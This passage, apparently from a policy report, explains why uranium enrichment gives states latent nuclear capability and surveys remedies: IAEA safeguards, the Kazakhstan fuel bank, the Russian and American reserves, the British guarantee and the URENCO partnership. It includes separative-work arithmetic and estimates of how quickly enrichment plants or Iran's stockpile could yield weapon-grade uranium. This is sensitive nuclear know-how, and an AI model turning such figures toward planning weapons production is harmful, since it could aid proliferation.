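# Fuel banks, multinational enrichment and renounced enrichment as ways to limit latent nuclear capability

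## Why uranium enrichment gives a state the option of a bomb

Uranium enrichment is an industrial process that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium above its natural level of about 0.7%. Most power reactors run on uranium at 3 to 5%, while a uranium bomb typically takes about 90%. The same machines can make both. A state that builds a plant to fuel its own reactors therefore also gains most of what it needs to make bomb material, whether or not it has any wish to do so. (Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. A state obtains it by reprocessing, which means separating it chemically from spent reactor fuel, and reprocessing raises many of the same difficulties.)

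Since the 1970s, governments have tried to remove the reason for national enrichment plants. Some have offered guaranteed supplies of fuel or a share in a plant that several countries own. Others have refused to sell the technology, or have supplied reactors in exchange for a promise not to enrich. This section explains the problem these schemes face by describing how enrichment works and how much of the work of making a bomb is already done once uranium has been enriched for fuel.

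### How centrifuges enrich uranium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with a small amount of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass. Most modern plants do this with gas centrifuges, tall, thin cylinders that spin a gaseous uranium compound very fast. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 concentrate slightly towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge puts out two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in and one slightly poorer.

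No single centrifuge can enrich uranium even to reactor grade in one step, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, so operators link the machines into cascades, in which each stage passes its richer stream forward and its poorer stream back. Cascades for reactor fuel and for weapons use the same centrifuges but connect them differently. A fuel plant runs many machines side by side to get a large flow through few stages, while a weapons cascade has more stages and a smaller flow. To switch from fuel to weapons material, an operator can re-pipe the machines or send the product through the existing cascade again as feed.

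By convention, the line between civil and military material is 20% uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, counts uranium below that level as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at or above it as high-enriched uranium (HEU). The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* classes HEU as "direct use" material, meaning that a bomb-maker would not have to enrich it further.

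### The arithmetic of separative work

The percentage alone is a poor guide to how much work a plant has done. A centrifuge full of a single pure isotope spins exactly as it would with a mixture and separates nothing. Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts in *Separation Theory*, by assigning a "value" to a quantity of gas according to its composition and measuring a machine by the value it adds. The value is the mass of the gas times a function of x, the fraction of uranium-235:

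V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either extreme, so a well-stripped waste stream counts as an achievement along with a rich product. An enrichment plant splits a mass of feed F into a product P and a waste stream T, which engineers call tails. The total mass balances, and so does the mass of uranium-235. The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

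S = P·V(x of product) + T·V(x of tails) − F·V(x of feed)

Separative work is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram is one separative work unit (SWU). According to an MIT class note, the industry finds the unit convenient because the cost of an enrichment job is proportional to the SWUs it requires, and a plant's yearly capacity can be stated in the same unit.

Making one kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, requires about 9.0 kg of natural uranium, from the mass balance (4 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3), and leaves 8.0 kg of tails. The value function is 2.924 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the enrichment takes about 5.3 SWU. One kilogram at 90% requires 218 kg of natural uranium and about 193 SWU.

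| Uranium-235 in product | Natural uranium per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | SWU still needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.0 kg | 5.3 | 65 | 66% |
| 20% | 48 kg | 38 | 18 | 90% |
| 60% | 145 kg | 125 | 4.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 218 kg | 193 | 0 | 100% |

As the last column shows, two thirds of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 4%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Nine tenths is done by 20%, where uranium legally stops being "low-enriched". The early stages take the most work because they process the most material. To produce 1 kg at 90%, an operator starts with 218 kg of natural uranium. At 4%, only 24 kg remain to be processed, because the plant has already removed most of the uranium-238. At 20%, 4.6 kg remain, and at 60%, 1.5 kg.

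These shares assume that the operator strips the tails down to 0.3% at every step. A state in a hurry could reduce the enrichment work by using more uranium. If it started with 4% fuel and discarded tails as rich as natural uranium, it would need about 50 SWU rather than 65 to produce a kilogram at 90%, but would use 27 kg of fuel rather than 24.

### What a plant for one reactor could make

Suppose a large power reactor uses 20 tonnes of 4% LEU a year. A plant needs a capacity of about 105,500 SWU a year to supply it. If the operator instead enriched natural uranium to 90%, the same capacity would yield about 547 kg a year, containing about 492 kg of uranium-235. This would use roughly 120 tonnes of natural uranium, compared with 180 tonnes for the reactor fuel, so the supply of feed would not limit production.

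The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. For HEU, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. A plant sized to fuel one power reactor could produce almost twenty significant quantities a year. A plant with a twentieth of that capacity, about 5,400 SWU a year, could still produce one annually, though it would be far too small to fuel a power station.

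Starting from a stock of fuel shortens the job further. Making one significant quantity takes some 1,800 SWU and about 670 kg of 4% LEU, around 3% of the reactor's yearly supply. The plant could theoretically do this in six days, but it would take longer in practice because the operator would first have to re-pipe or refill the cascades.

The significant quantity is also not a count of bombs. The IAEA says that it allows for losses in manufacture and should not be confused with a critical mass. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, George Moore (2025) objects to the common practice of treating it as the minimum needed for a weapon, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium while the IAEA uses 8 kg. Skilled designers may need less than the IAEA's figure, so "twenty" could underestimate the number of weapons.

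Enriched uranium isn't a weapon. A state still has to turn the gas into metal, machine it, and build the explosives and electronics around it. The IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium (HEU) into finished bomb components takes 7 to 10 days if the HEU is already metal, one to three weeks if it is in a pure compound, and 3 to 12 months if the starting material is enriched below 20%. Those estimates assume that the state already has the workshops, has tested the processes and has the non-nuclear parts ready. A state that has done none of this is much further from a bomb than its enrichment capacity suggests. Still, getting the material has usually been the hardest part of making a bomb, and an enrichment plant supplies it.

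### Latency and hedging

A state has latent nuclear capability, or latency, if it could make a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not made one. Hedging is deliberately keeping that ability in reserve. In *Never Say Never Again*, published in *International Security*, Ariel Levite describes hedging as a national strategy between pursuing a weapon and giving up the pursuit. He uses it to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. He argues that many governments stopped short of a weapon or reversed course, mainly because of a political climate that the United States created.

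An outsider can count a state's centrifuges, but its reasons for owning them are harder to establish, and a state hedging towards a bomb may own the same plant as one that is merely cautious. Levite (2019) urged scholars to consider alternative explanations for the nuclear activity they observe and to take care over the primary evidence. Many of the possible explanations are innocent. The IAEA expert report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) lists doubts about foreign suppliers, prestige, industrial spin-offs, export earnings and economics among the motives for building fuel plants, and adds that a few states had wanted a weapon or the option of one.

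The same experts noted that states that wanted nuclear weapons mostly used dedicated military programmes, and that civil fuel plants helped in only a few instances. This is a fair objection to treating every enrichment plant as a disguised bomb project. It is a weaker guide to the future, because few states had a civil enrichment plant to misuse during those decades. The group still concluded that it was undesirable for every state with a nuclear programme to set up its own enrichment and reprocessing.

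### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep that promise. It also commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use.

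Article IV of the NPT does not mention enrichment by name, and governments dispute whether it gives states a right to enrich. There is less dispute that the treaty does not ban enrichment. The Arms Control Association (2026), a US research and advocacy group, notes that Saudi Arabia, as a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, can legally pursue enrichment under inspection. The IAEA's expert group said that a state that honours its non-proliferation promises faces no legal barrier to developing a complete national fuel cycle. A member can therefore build an enrichment plant for one reactor, run it for years and stockpile LEU without breaking any rule.

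A state can also leave the NPT, because Article X lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Specialists call the resulting danger "breakout", in which a state acquires enrichment or reprocessing plants as a treaty member, withdraws, and then uses the plants to make weapons without inspectors present. By 2005 the nearest case was North Korea, which announced its withdrawal after the IAEA's board had found it in further breach of its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's experts noted that the UN Security Council had taken no action in response, and that most of North Korea's nuclear plant dated from before it joined the treaty.

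### What safeguards detect

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. Article III of the NPT requires every non-nuclear-weapon member to accept them on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that it keeps its treaty obligations. Operators declare what they hold. Inspectors then compare the records with their own measurements, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

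Inspectors try to visit often enough to notice if anyone removes one significant quantity between visits, whether all at once or in small amounts over a year. They also look for undeclared production, which at an enrichment plant would mean using the cascades to enrich uranium to a higher level than the operator has declared. Moore shows that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, which the underfunded agency could hardly afford, so changing the figure has become a political matter among the member states.

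Under this system, inspectors went where states declared material to be, so they could easily miss undeclared activities. The discovery of illicit weapons work in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s exposed this weakness. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 that led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state signs in addition to its basic one. According to the Arms Control Association, the protocol gives inspectors access to places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, including centrifuge workshops, research laboratories and uranium mines. The state must also report more about its research and imports, and inspectors can visit at short notice, enter undeclared sites and take environmental samples over wide areas. The NPT does not require any of this, but 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, have ratified such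 protocols.

The protocol matters especially for enrichment because the basic agreement gives inspectors little chance of finding a secret plant. Such a plant is a real possibility, since one too small to fuel a power station could still make a significant quantity a year. If a state has both agreements in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999.

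Even this verdict does not reduce latency, because the plant, the trained staff and the stock of LEU are all lawful and stay in place. The verdict concerns what a state is doing with its nuclear material, and a state may earn it while owning enough centrifuges to produce twenty significant quantities a year. The IAEA does map the technical routes by which a country could obtain bomb material, which it calls acquisition path analysis, but it does not judge whether the country intends to take one. Inspection gives other governments warning, and the risk of early detection may deter a state from starting, though the agency concedes that nobody can really quantify this effect.

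In Iran, inspectors have lost track of the material. Iran implemented an Additional Protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal but suspended it in 2021. Its last known stock includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, thought Iran could build as many as ten bombs from this uranium if it chose to, according to an Associated Press report that Castanet carried in November 2025, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The formula above supports his estimate. The uranium contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and enriching it to 90% would take about 1,330 SWU, less than five days' work for the plant for one reactor.

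Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites after Israel and the United States struck them in June 2025. A year and a half later The Business Times, in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not locate the enriched uranium or conclude that none had been diverted. Before the strikes, the agency's staff had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Their records showed how much material existed, but they had no way to keep access to it afterwards.

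### Four kinds of remedy

If inspection cannot reduce latency, reducing it requires changing who owns enrichment plants or who wants them. In 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and leave the safer parts to nations. The United States presented a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations the same year, but it was never put into effect.

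The most systematic later survey is the IAEA's of 2005. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, appointed a group of experts for it in June 2004 under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards. The group compared each option with the status quo, a national plant under ordinary safeguards, on how well it would protect against proliferation and assure supply. It noted that these two aims are hard to satisfy together. Not all members agreed that such arrangements were desirable or even feasible.

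The group's classification has three types, based on ownership. Type I offers assurances of service without ownership of facilities, Type II converts existing national plants into multinational ones, and Type III builds new joint plants. For enrichment, Types II and III raise much the same question of who controls the machines, so both can count as shared ownership. The group also discussed refusals to sell technology and promises to give up enrichment, but gave neither a type of its own. Adding these two to service assurances and shared ownership makes four kinds of remedy.

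**Guaranteed supply** gives a state less reason to enrich at home, because it need not fear a cut-off. The experts distinguished three levels of guarantee, backed by the enrichment companies, a consortium of governments or the IAEA. The best-known form is a fuel bank, a reserve of LEU for a state whose normal supply has failed. Supply guarantees spread no know-how and are easy to set up, though someone must pay to keep capacity idle. The group's own evidence suggests that their appeal is limited, because the market already gave many customers most of the security a guarantee would provide. Over two years, one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies.

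**Shared ownership** allows enrichment plants but puts several states in charge of each. Foreign partners and a multinational staff make diversion harder to hide and give the host more to lose from breakout, and a few joint plants can replace many national ones. However, partners could learn the technology and use it at home. Designs therefore differ in how much access they allow. Some make the states full partners in the technology, while others give them only a share of the output. Under black-box supply, the host may not open or study the machines.

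**Limits on technology sales** already exist under the NPT, which forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states except under safeguards. Stricter proposals would deny enrichment technology to states that do not yet have it. The experts reported that many governments saw these proposals as inconsistent with Article IV and opposed new restrictions without equivalent progress on disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states. ElBaradei had told the experts at their first meeting that a new approach would have to go beyond outright denial to succeed.

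**Renunciation** is a state's promise not to enrich. In the IAEA's scheme it is mostly a condition of a supply guarantee: the customer would give up building and operating sensitive plants, at least for the length of the contract, and accept the Additional Protocol. The group thought such agreements had to be voluntary, because a rule confining enrichment to multinational plants would change the scope of Article IV. Non-nuclear-weapon states would probably accept that change only if it applied to everyone and came with further steps towards disarmament. The group did not settle how much enrichment research a state could keep after renouncing construction. A pilot plant could have more or less than the 5,400 SWU a year needed for one significant quantity.

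## The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan and other guaranteed reserves

The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan. It will sell this uranium to an eligible member state that cannot get any elsewhere. Russia and the United States hold reserves of their own, and Britain has designed a guarantee that involves no stock. All four schemes are meant to ease the fear of a cut-off in supply, and they leave states free to build enrichment plants.

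### From a private offer to a full warehouse

When President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the United Nations in 1953, he imagined it holding a bank of fissionable material for peaceful use, according to Tariq Rauf, who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel guarantees from 2003 to 2012 (Rauf, 2015). ElBaradei took up the subject again in 2003, and about a dozen proposals followed over the next four years.

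The proposal that led to the bank came from outside government. In September 2006 Sam Nunn, a former US senator, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation he co-chaired. The investor Warren Buffett put up the money. According to *The IAEA LEU Bank*, NTI's own history of the project, the offer required member states to add $100 million and the IAEA to approve the reserve. Buffett wanted governments to show their support in cash. He also set a two-year deadline, which he later extended by a year three times.

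The United States pledged $50 million in December 2007. Norway followed with $5 million, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with $10 million and the European Union with up to €24.4 million (about $32 million at the time). Kuwait's $10 million took the total past the target in March 2009.

Winning approval for the fuel bank took longer than raising the money. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved it on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. A year earlier the Board had approved a similar Russian reserve by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions. Horner's country-by-country record in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* suggests that the opposition had softened without turning into support. None of the eight states that opposed the Russian plan voted for the IAEA bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt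 and Malaysia had left the Board by then.

Kazakhstan was the only country to offer a site. It proposed the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen (also called Ust-Kamenogorsk), which had long experience of handling uranium. Negotiations on the host agreement took nearly three and a half years, a delay that Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. The two parties signed on 27 August 2015. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium and pays one euro a year in rent, while Kazakhstan runs the storage facility and pays for storage. The agreement lasts ten years and renews automatically unless one side ends it.

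The warehouse opened empty on 29 August 2017. The IAEA then bought the uranium by open tender, in its largest purchase until then. World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank* reports that the agency kept the price secret to avoid moving the market. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered another 28 on 10 December, thirteen years after Nunn's offer.

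### How a state would withdraw fuel

Under the IAEA's published criteria, a state can request LEU from the bank only if "exceptional circumstances" have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant and the state has been unable to find a replacement on the market, from another government or by any other means. NTI adds that the cause must not be technical or commercial, so a payment dispute with a supplier would not qualify. The clearest qualifying case would be a supplier government stopping exports for political reasons.

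The state must then pass a safeguards test. It needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the basic kind the NPT requires. The IAEA must have found no diversion of declared material in the country in its latest annual safeguards report, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue there. The state does not need an Additional Protocol. India fails the test because it keeps some of its reactors outside safeguards. It still voted for the bank and said it would like to take part in such schemes as a supplier.

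The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria. He has to keep the Board informed but does not need its vote, which protects the applicant from a political quarrel when it needs fuel. The protection is incomplete, because governments on the Board can raise a safeguards issue about a country, and the country cannot buy while the Board is considering the issue. The bank would therefore turn away many governments under suspicion, which are also among those most likely to lose their suppliers for political reasons.

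States that export nuclear material often keep a right to approve its transfer to anyone else, and some wanted to keep that right over uranium sold to the bank. The IAEA's staff objected that a guarantee is not credible if a third government can veto each delivery. Rauf agreed and urged suppliers to give up that right. The standard supply agreement still makes the uranium subject to any conditions the IAEA needs in order to meet its obligations to the countries that mined or enriched it. How far a supplier can still object depends on the purchase contracts.

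An approved state signs a supply agreement with the IAEA. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply. Without the agency's consent, it may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on. The ban on further enrichment matters because a state using the bank may own an enrichment plant. One reload for a large reactor is about 30 tonnes. At 4% enrichment, that would be enough starting material for about 45 significant quantities, using the earlier figure of 670 kg each. A state that broke the agreement would be reported to the UN Security Council.

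Before any uranium is shipped, the state pays the full cost of restocking the bank. If the crisis that cut off its supply has also raised the price of uranium, it pays the higher price. The plant's staff then prepare the cylinders, which the IAEA must recertify periodically to keep them legal to transport. The recipient takes ownership at Oskemen and is liable for any accident from then on.

Kazakhstan has no sea coast, so the cylinders leave by train and have to cross Russia or China to reach most customers. The nearest port, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail. The IAEA has transit agreements with both countries, and Russia has promised not to interfere with the cargo. Orano's delivery showed that the Russian route works, as Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The uranium travelled by lorry, ship and train for more than four weeks. However, the route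 has not been tested when a transit country objects to a shipment. A state that had lost its fuel in a quarrel with Russia would probably prefer to go through China.

### What 90 tonnes covers

Ninety tonnes is typically enough for the first full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, or for three later reloads, since operators replace only part of the core each time they refuel. The IAEA says this would power a large city for three years. American reactors use less per year. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) that the country's 96 large reactors need about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year, or 21 tonnes each. At that rate the bank could supply one reactor for a little over four years.

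The stock would give a country with one or two reactors time to find another supplier or settle the dispute, but a country with ten would use it up in about five months. A US State Department official told Horner that the bank was for countries "just starting out" and that India's programme was already far too large for it. If two countries lost their supply at once, they would have to share the stock.

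The Board kept the bank small partly to avoid distorting the commercial market. Rauf points out that the market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, while the bank holds enough for three. Because reactors need different enrichment levels, in 2015 he outlined a stock at 1.6%, 3.2% and 4.95% that could provide at least one reload for each design then on sale.

### The gap between hexafluoride and finished fuel

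The bank holds uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. A reactor cannot burn it in this form. According to GAO, a plant first has to remove the fluorine and turn the uranium into an oxide powder, a step called deconversion. A fabricator then presses the powder into ceramic pellets, loads the pellets into zirconium-alloy tubes to make fuel rods, and bundles the rods into assemblies. The IAEA does not provide any of these services, so a customer needs its own fabrication plant or a contract with someone else's.

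Many customers would need a fabrication contract. Of the 31 countries with power reactors in 2017, only 14 could make their own fuel, according to Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low-enriched uranium* (2017). Russia held about 35% of the world market for manufactured fuel, according to the same article. If a country bought finished assemblies from a single supplier and was cut off for political reasons, it would lose both enrichment and fabrication. The bank would replace only the enrichment, so the country would still have to find a fabricator able to make assemblies for its type of reactor.

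Some supporters of the bank, as well as early critics, wanted it to include fuel fabrication. The main objection was that assemblies differ between reactor designs, so a bank of finished fuel would need a separate stock for each, whereas most of the world's reactors can use fuel made from the same uranium hexafluoride. Another reason, Rauf told NTI, was that fabrication, unlike enrichment, is not sensitive for proliferation.

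That is a good reason to deal with enrichment first if the aim is to stop the technology spreading. It matters less to a government that wants a reliable electricity supply. Such a government needs fuel it can load into its reactors, and a guarantee of uranium hexafluoride alone covers only part of the risk it is worried about.

### Why users do not have to give up enrichment

The IAEA's 2005 expert group treated renouncing enrichment mostly as a condition of a supply guarantee. The fuel bank has no such condition, so a state that owns or is building an enrichment plant can still buy from it.

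Some early supporters of fuel banks wanted recipients to give up enrichment at home. Many of the developing countries that might have used a bank objected because they saw this condition as an attack on their rights under the NPT. Hamad Alkaabi, the UAE's ambassador to the IAEA, told NTI that the early versions may have left some "mistrust" around the 2006 offer, although it contained no such demand. The IAEA's staff tried to settle the matter in the plan they put to the Board in November 2010, which stated that the right to buy from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to develop a national fuel cycle. The State Department official told Horner that the tone of the document resulted from discussions with other governments.

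Six states abstained even on those terms, including Argentina and Brazil, which had small enrichment plants. Requiring states to renounce enrichment would probably have revived the opposition that the Russian plan had met, and the bank's supporters wanted consensus as well as a majority.

The concession got the bank approved but made it less effective at limiting latency. In return for the guarantee, a customer accepts only the ordinary conditions on how it uses the fuel. A government that wants to keep the option of building a bomb can therefore accept the guarantee and still build an enrichment plant. The bank can influence only a government that fears losing its fuel supply and would rather not pay for its own plant.

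### The Russian and American reserves and the British guarantee

Russia's reserve is at Angarsk in Siberia, on the site of an enrichment centre in which other countries can hold shares. It contains 120 tonnes of LEU, which the IAEA valued at about $250 million in 2010. Russia owns the uranium and pays for its upkeep. According to Harvey, in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, the terms are close to those of the IAEA bank. The buyer must be a non-nuclear-weapon state with a clean safeguards record, and its supply must have been cut off for reasons unrelated to its non-proliferation record or unpaid bills. The buyer does not have to give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol. As with the IAEA bank, it must arrange fuel fabrication itself.

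The IAEA's director general decides on requests. Russia then hands the uranium to the agency at St Petersburg, and the agency passes it to the buyer at the market price. Russia has agreed in advance to such transfers, so it has no formal veto, but the uranium is on Russian soil until Russia delivers it. A country that feared a Russian cut-off would have to trust Russia to honour its agreement with the IAEA even while refusing to supply that country directly.

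The American Assured Fuel Supply is the largest of the reserves. The US Department of Energy (DOE) made it by diluting 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium. This produced about 290 tonnes of LEU, about 60 of which went to pay for the work. The remaining 230 tonnes or so would provide about six reloads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, according to DOE's notice in the Federal Register (2011). The fuel company Westinghouse stores the uranium in South Carolina as hexafluoride enriched to 4.95%.

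Both American and foreign reactor operators may apply, because Congress asked for domestic users to have access. A foreign operator has to buy through an American company, which needs an export licence. The department must first confirm that the market cannot solve the disruption and that a foreign user has "good nonproliferation credentials", a phrase the notice does not define. An internal committee then advises the Secretary of Energy, and the State Department must also agree to a foreign sale. An application form that the department published in the Federal Register (2013) covers unresolved safeguards issues with the IAEA but not whether the country enriches uranium.

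The US government therefore controls every stage of a sale. The reserve could help a country that had lost a Russian or European supplier, but it gives no protection against a US cut-off, which may be the kind many governments have in mind.

Britain's scheme, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, is a standard contract between a supplier government, a customer government and the IAEA, with no uranium held in reserve. The British government first proposed it in 2007 under the name "enrichment bonds", and it took effect in 2011. The three parties sign it alongside an ordinary commercial deal for enrichment, and the supplier government promises not to block the exports. Other supplier countries can use the contract too. Its text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), requires the customer to belong to the NPT and to pass much the same safeguards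 test as a buyer from the bank.

The promise has large exceptions. The supplier may suspend the export licence if its international obligations or its own published licensing standards require it to. Those standards include domestic law, which a government can change. The supplier must suspend the licence if the IAEA can no longer confirm that the customer meets the safeguards conditions. After a suspension, it may ask for the return of uranium already delivered. The agreement lasts at most three years and doesn't help a customer whose supplier has a fire or goes bankrupt. Its main attraction is that it costs almost nothing and directly addresses the most likely form of political cut-off, in which a government stops its own companies from exporting.

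| | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply | British guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes | No stock |
| Owner of the uranium | IAEA | Russia, until delivery to the IAEA | US Department of Energy | The parties to the commercial contract |
| Trigger | Exceptional disruption that no other supplier can make good | Disruption unrelated to non-proliferation or unpaid bills | Disruption that the market cannot solve | None: the promise runs alongside the contract |
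| Who decides | IAEA director general | IAEA director general | US Secretary of Energy, with State Department agreement for foreign sales | Supplier government, after the IAEA confirms eligibility |
| Main conditions | Comprehensive safeguards, no open issue at the Board | Non-nuclear-weapon state, no open issue at the Board | "Good nonproliferation credentials", US export licence | NPT membership, comprehensive safeguards, no open issue at the Board |
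| Renunciation of enrichment | Not required | Not required | Not among the published requirements | Not required |

The three physical reserves together hold about 440 tonnes, less than a quarter of what American reactors use in a year.

### Whether anyone has used them

According to the Ulba plant's latest statement on the matter, no state had asked for uranium from the IAEA bank. The Astana Times reported the statement in *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, published in August of 2025 or an earlier year.

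As of June 2024, the US Department of Energy had never released uranium from the American reserve to meet a supply disruption, according to DOE's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing to renew the reserve's application form. The department had also never collected the information the form asks for, which implies that nobody had applied. A few months earlier, its nuclear security agency had assumed ten applicants a year when estimating the paperwork in NNSA's *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2024).

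The evidence on the other two schemes is weaker. Harvey found that no state had signed up to the Angarsk reserve by March 2010, but Russia and the IAEA had only just agreed to create it. It is also unclear whether any governments have signed an agreement on the British model. The department stated in its filing that LEU supply has never been completely disrupted. If that is right, no state can have met the conditions for buying from Angarsk before mid-2024.

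### Whether an unused reserve has failed

The IAEA bank has had no customers, although donors pledged about $150 million for it and it took thirteen years to fill. Its supporters answer that it works like insurance, which is not wasted if no one ever makes a claim. In 2010 the IAEA's staff described the bank as "designed to be used rarely". Laura Holgate, who worked on the proposal at NTI, said, "No one loses if the LEU is not used." On this view, the bank succeeds whenever a country feels safe enough to do without an enrichment plant and then buys all its fuel on the market.

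The supporters are right that withdrawals are the wrong measure, because a run of them would mean that the fuel market had broken down. The money is also not lost, because stored uranium keeps its market value. In 2015 Rauf expected the uranium, its cylinders and their transport packaging to cost at least $130 million, most of the budget. Any state that withdraws fuel has to pay for its replacement. If no state ever withdraws any, the donors will have paid for the administration and the delay, and tied up some capital.

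If the bank is a form of insurance, a lack of orders is compatible with success, but it is equally compatible with the bank having had no effect on anyone. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the IAEA bank has no policyholders to count, because states do not enrol or pay a premium before they need fuel. Participation in the British scheme would be better evidence, since governments have to sign before any trouble starts, but there is no clear evidence that any have.

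The bank was meant to discourage new enrichment plants, so its success depends on whether any government decided against one because of it. The UAE ruled out enrichment and gave $10 million to the bank, but the bank does not seem to have prompted its decision on enrichment. Alkaabi told NTI that the UAE supported the bank because the idea fitted its policy of relying on the international market, and the bank held no uranium until more than ten years after the pledge. Harvey doubted in 2010 that a reserve would persuade Iran to scrap plants it had already paid for and fortified. He thought a reserve might reduce demand for enrichment elsewhere, but expected few or no states that already trusted the market to join the Angarsk scheme.

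The fuel bank may offer too little to persuade even a government that sincerely fears a cut-off to forgo enrichment. It could supply one reactor for a few years, does not cover fuel fabrication, and becomes unavailable if the IAEA Board takes up a safeguards issue. It best suits a country with one or two reactors, which has the weakest commercial case for an enrichment plant anyway. As a country adds reactors, a national plant makes more commercial sense and the bank could meet less of the country's needs.

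## URENCO: enrichment owned by three countries

Urenco enriches uranium at plants in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities share the remaining third. It has operated since the early 1970s, and advocates of joint plants elsewhere, including for Iran, often take it as their model. Urenco's founding states agreed to enrich together under a treaty that lets any one of them block exports of the technology, whereas the fuel reserves leave each state to decide alone whether to enrich.

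### Why the three governments combined their centrifuge work

In the late 1960s Western Europe bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States. American plants used gaseous diffusion, an older method that needs far more electricity than centrifuges. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing centrifuges, and on 4 March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to combine the work. According to the preamble, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), all three expected nuclear power to grow quickly, wanted a substantial enrichment capacity in Europe to fuel it, and thought a joint industry would help European integration.

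The governments stated their separate aims less explicitly, but the way they divided the work gives some indication of them. According to Hansard (1969), the record of the British parliament, they planned two companies. One, based in Britain, would own and run the plants, and the other, based in Germany, would design and build them. The first plants, at Capenhurst in England and at Almelo, would have a combined capacity of 350,000 SWU a year, enough for about three large reactors.

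Britain already had nuclear weapons and had enriched uranium for them at Capenhurst. The treaty let Britain share the cost of a new technology and brought it closer to the European Community, which it was trying to join. The Netherlands got a plant, work for its engineering firms and a vote equal to those of two much larger countries.

West Germany had the most to gain politically. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory and had signed the NPT a few months before the Almelo treaty, but a purely German enrichment plant would still have alarmed its neighbours. Under the treaty it could build centrifuges and secure a fuel supply while the first plants were in other countries. Its own plant, at Gronau near the Dutch border, did not start enriching uranium until 1985.

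The treaty also gives the partners a stronger guarantee of supply than any fuel bank offers. The joint companies must do their best to meet every order from a customer in the three countries, even if they have to build new capacity. If a partner provides the missing finance, the companies must accept the order.

### What each partner can veto

Each government, or a company it nominates, has the right to a third of the business. The Dutch state holds its third through a holding company, and the utilities RWE and E.ON split the German third equally. The governments' power over exports comes from the treaty and does not depend on these shares.

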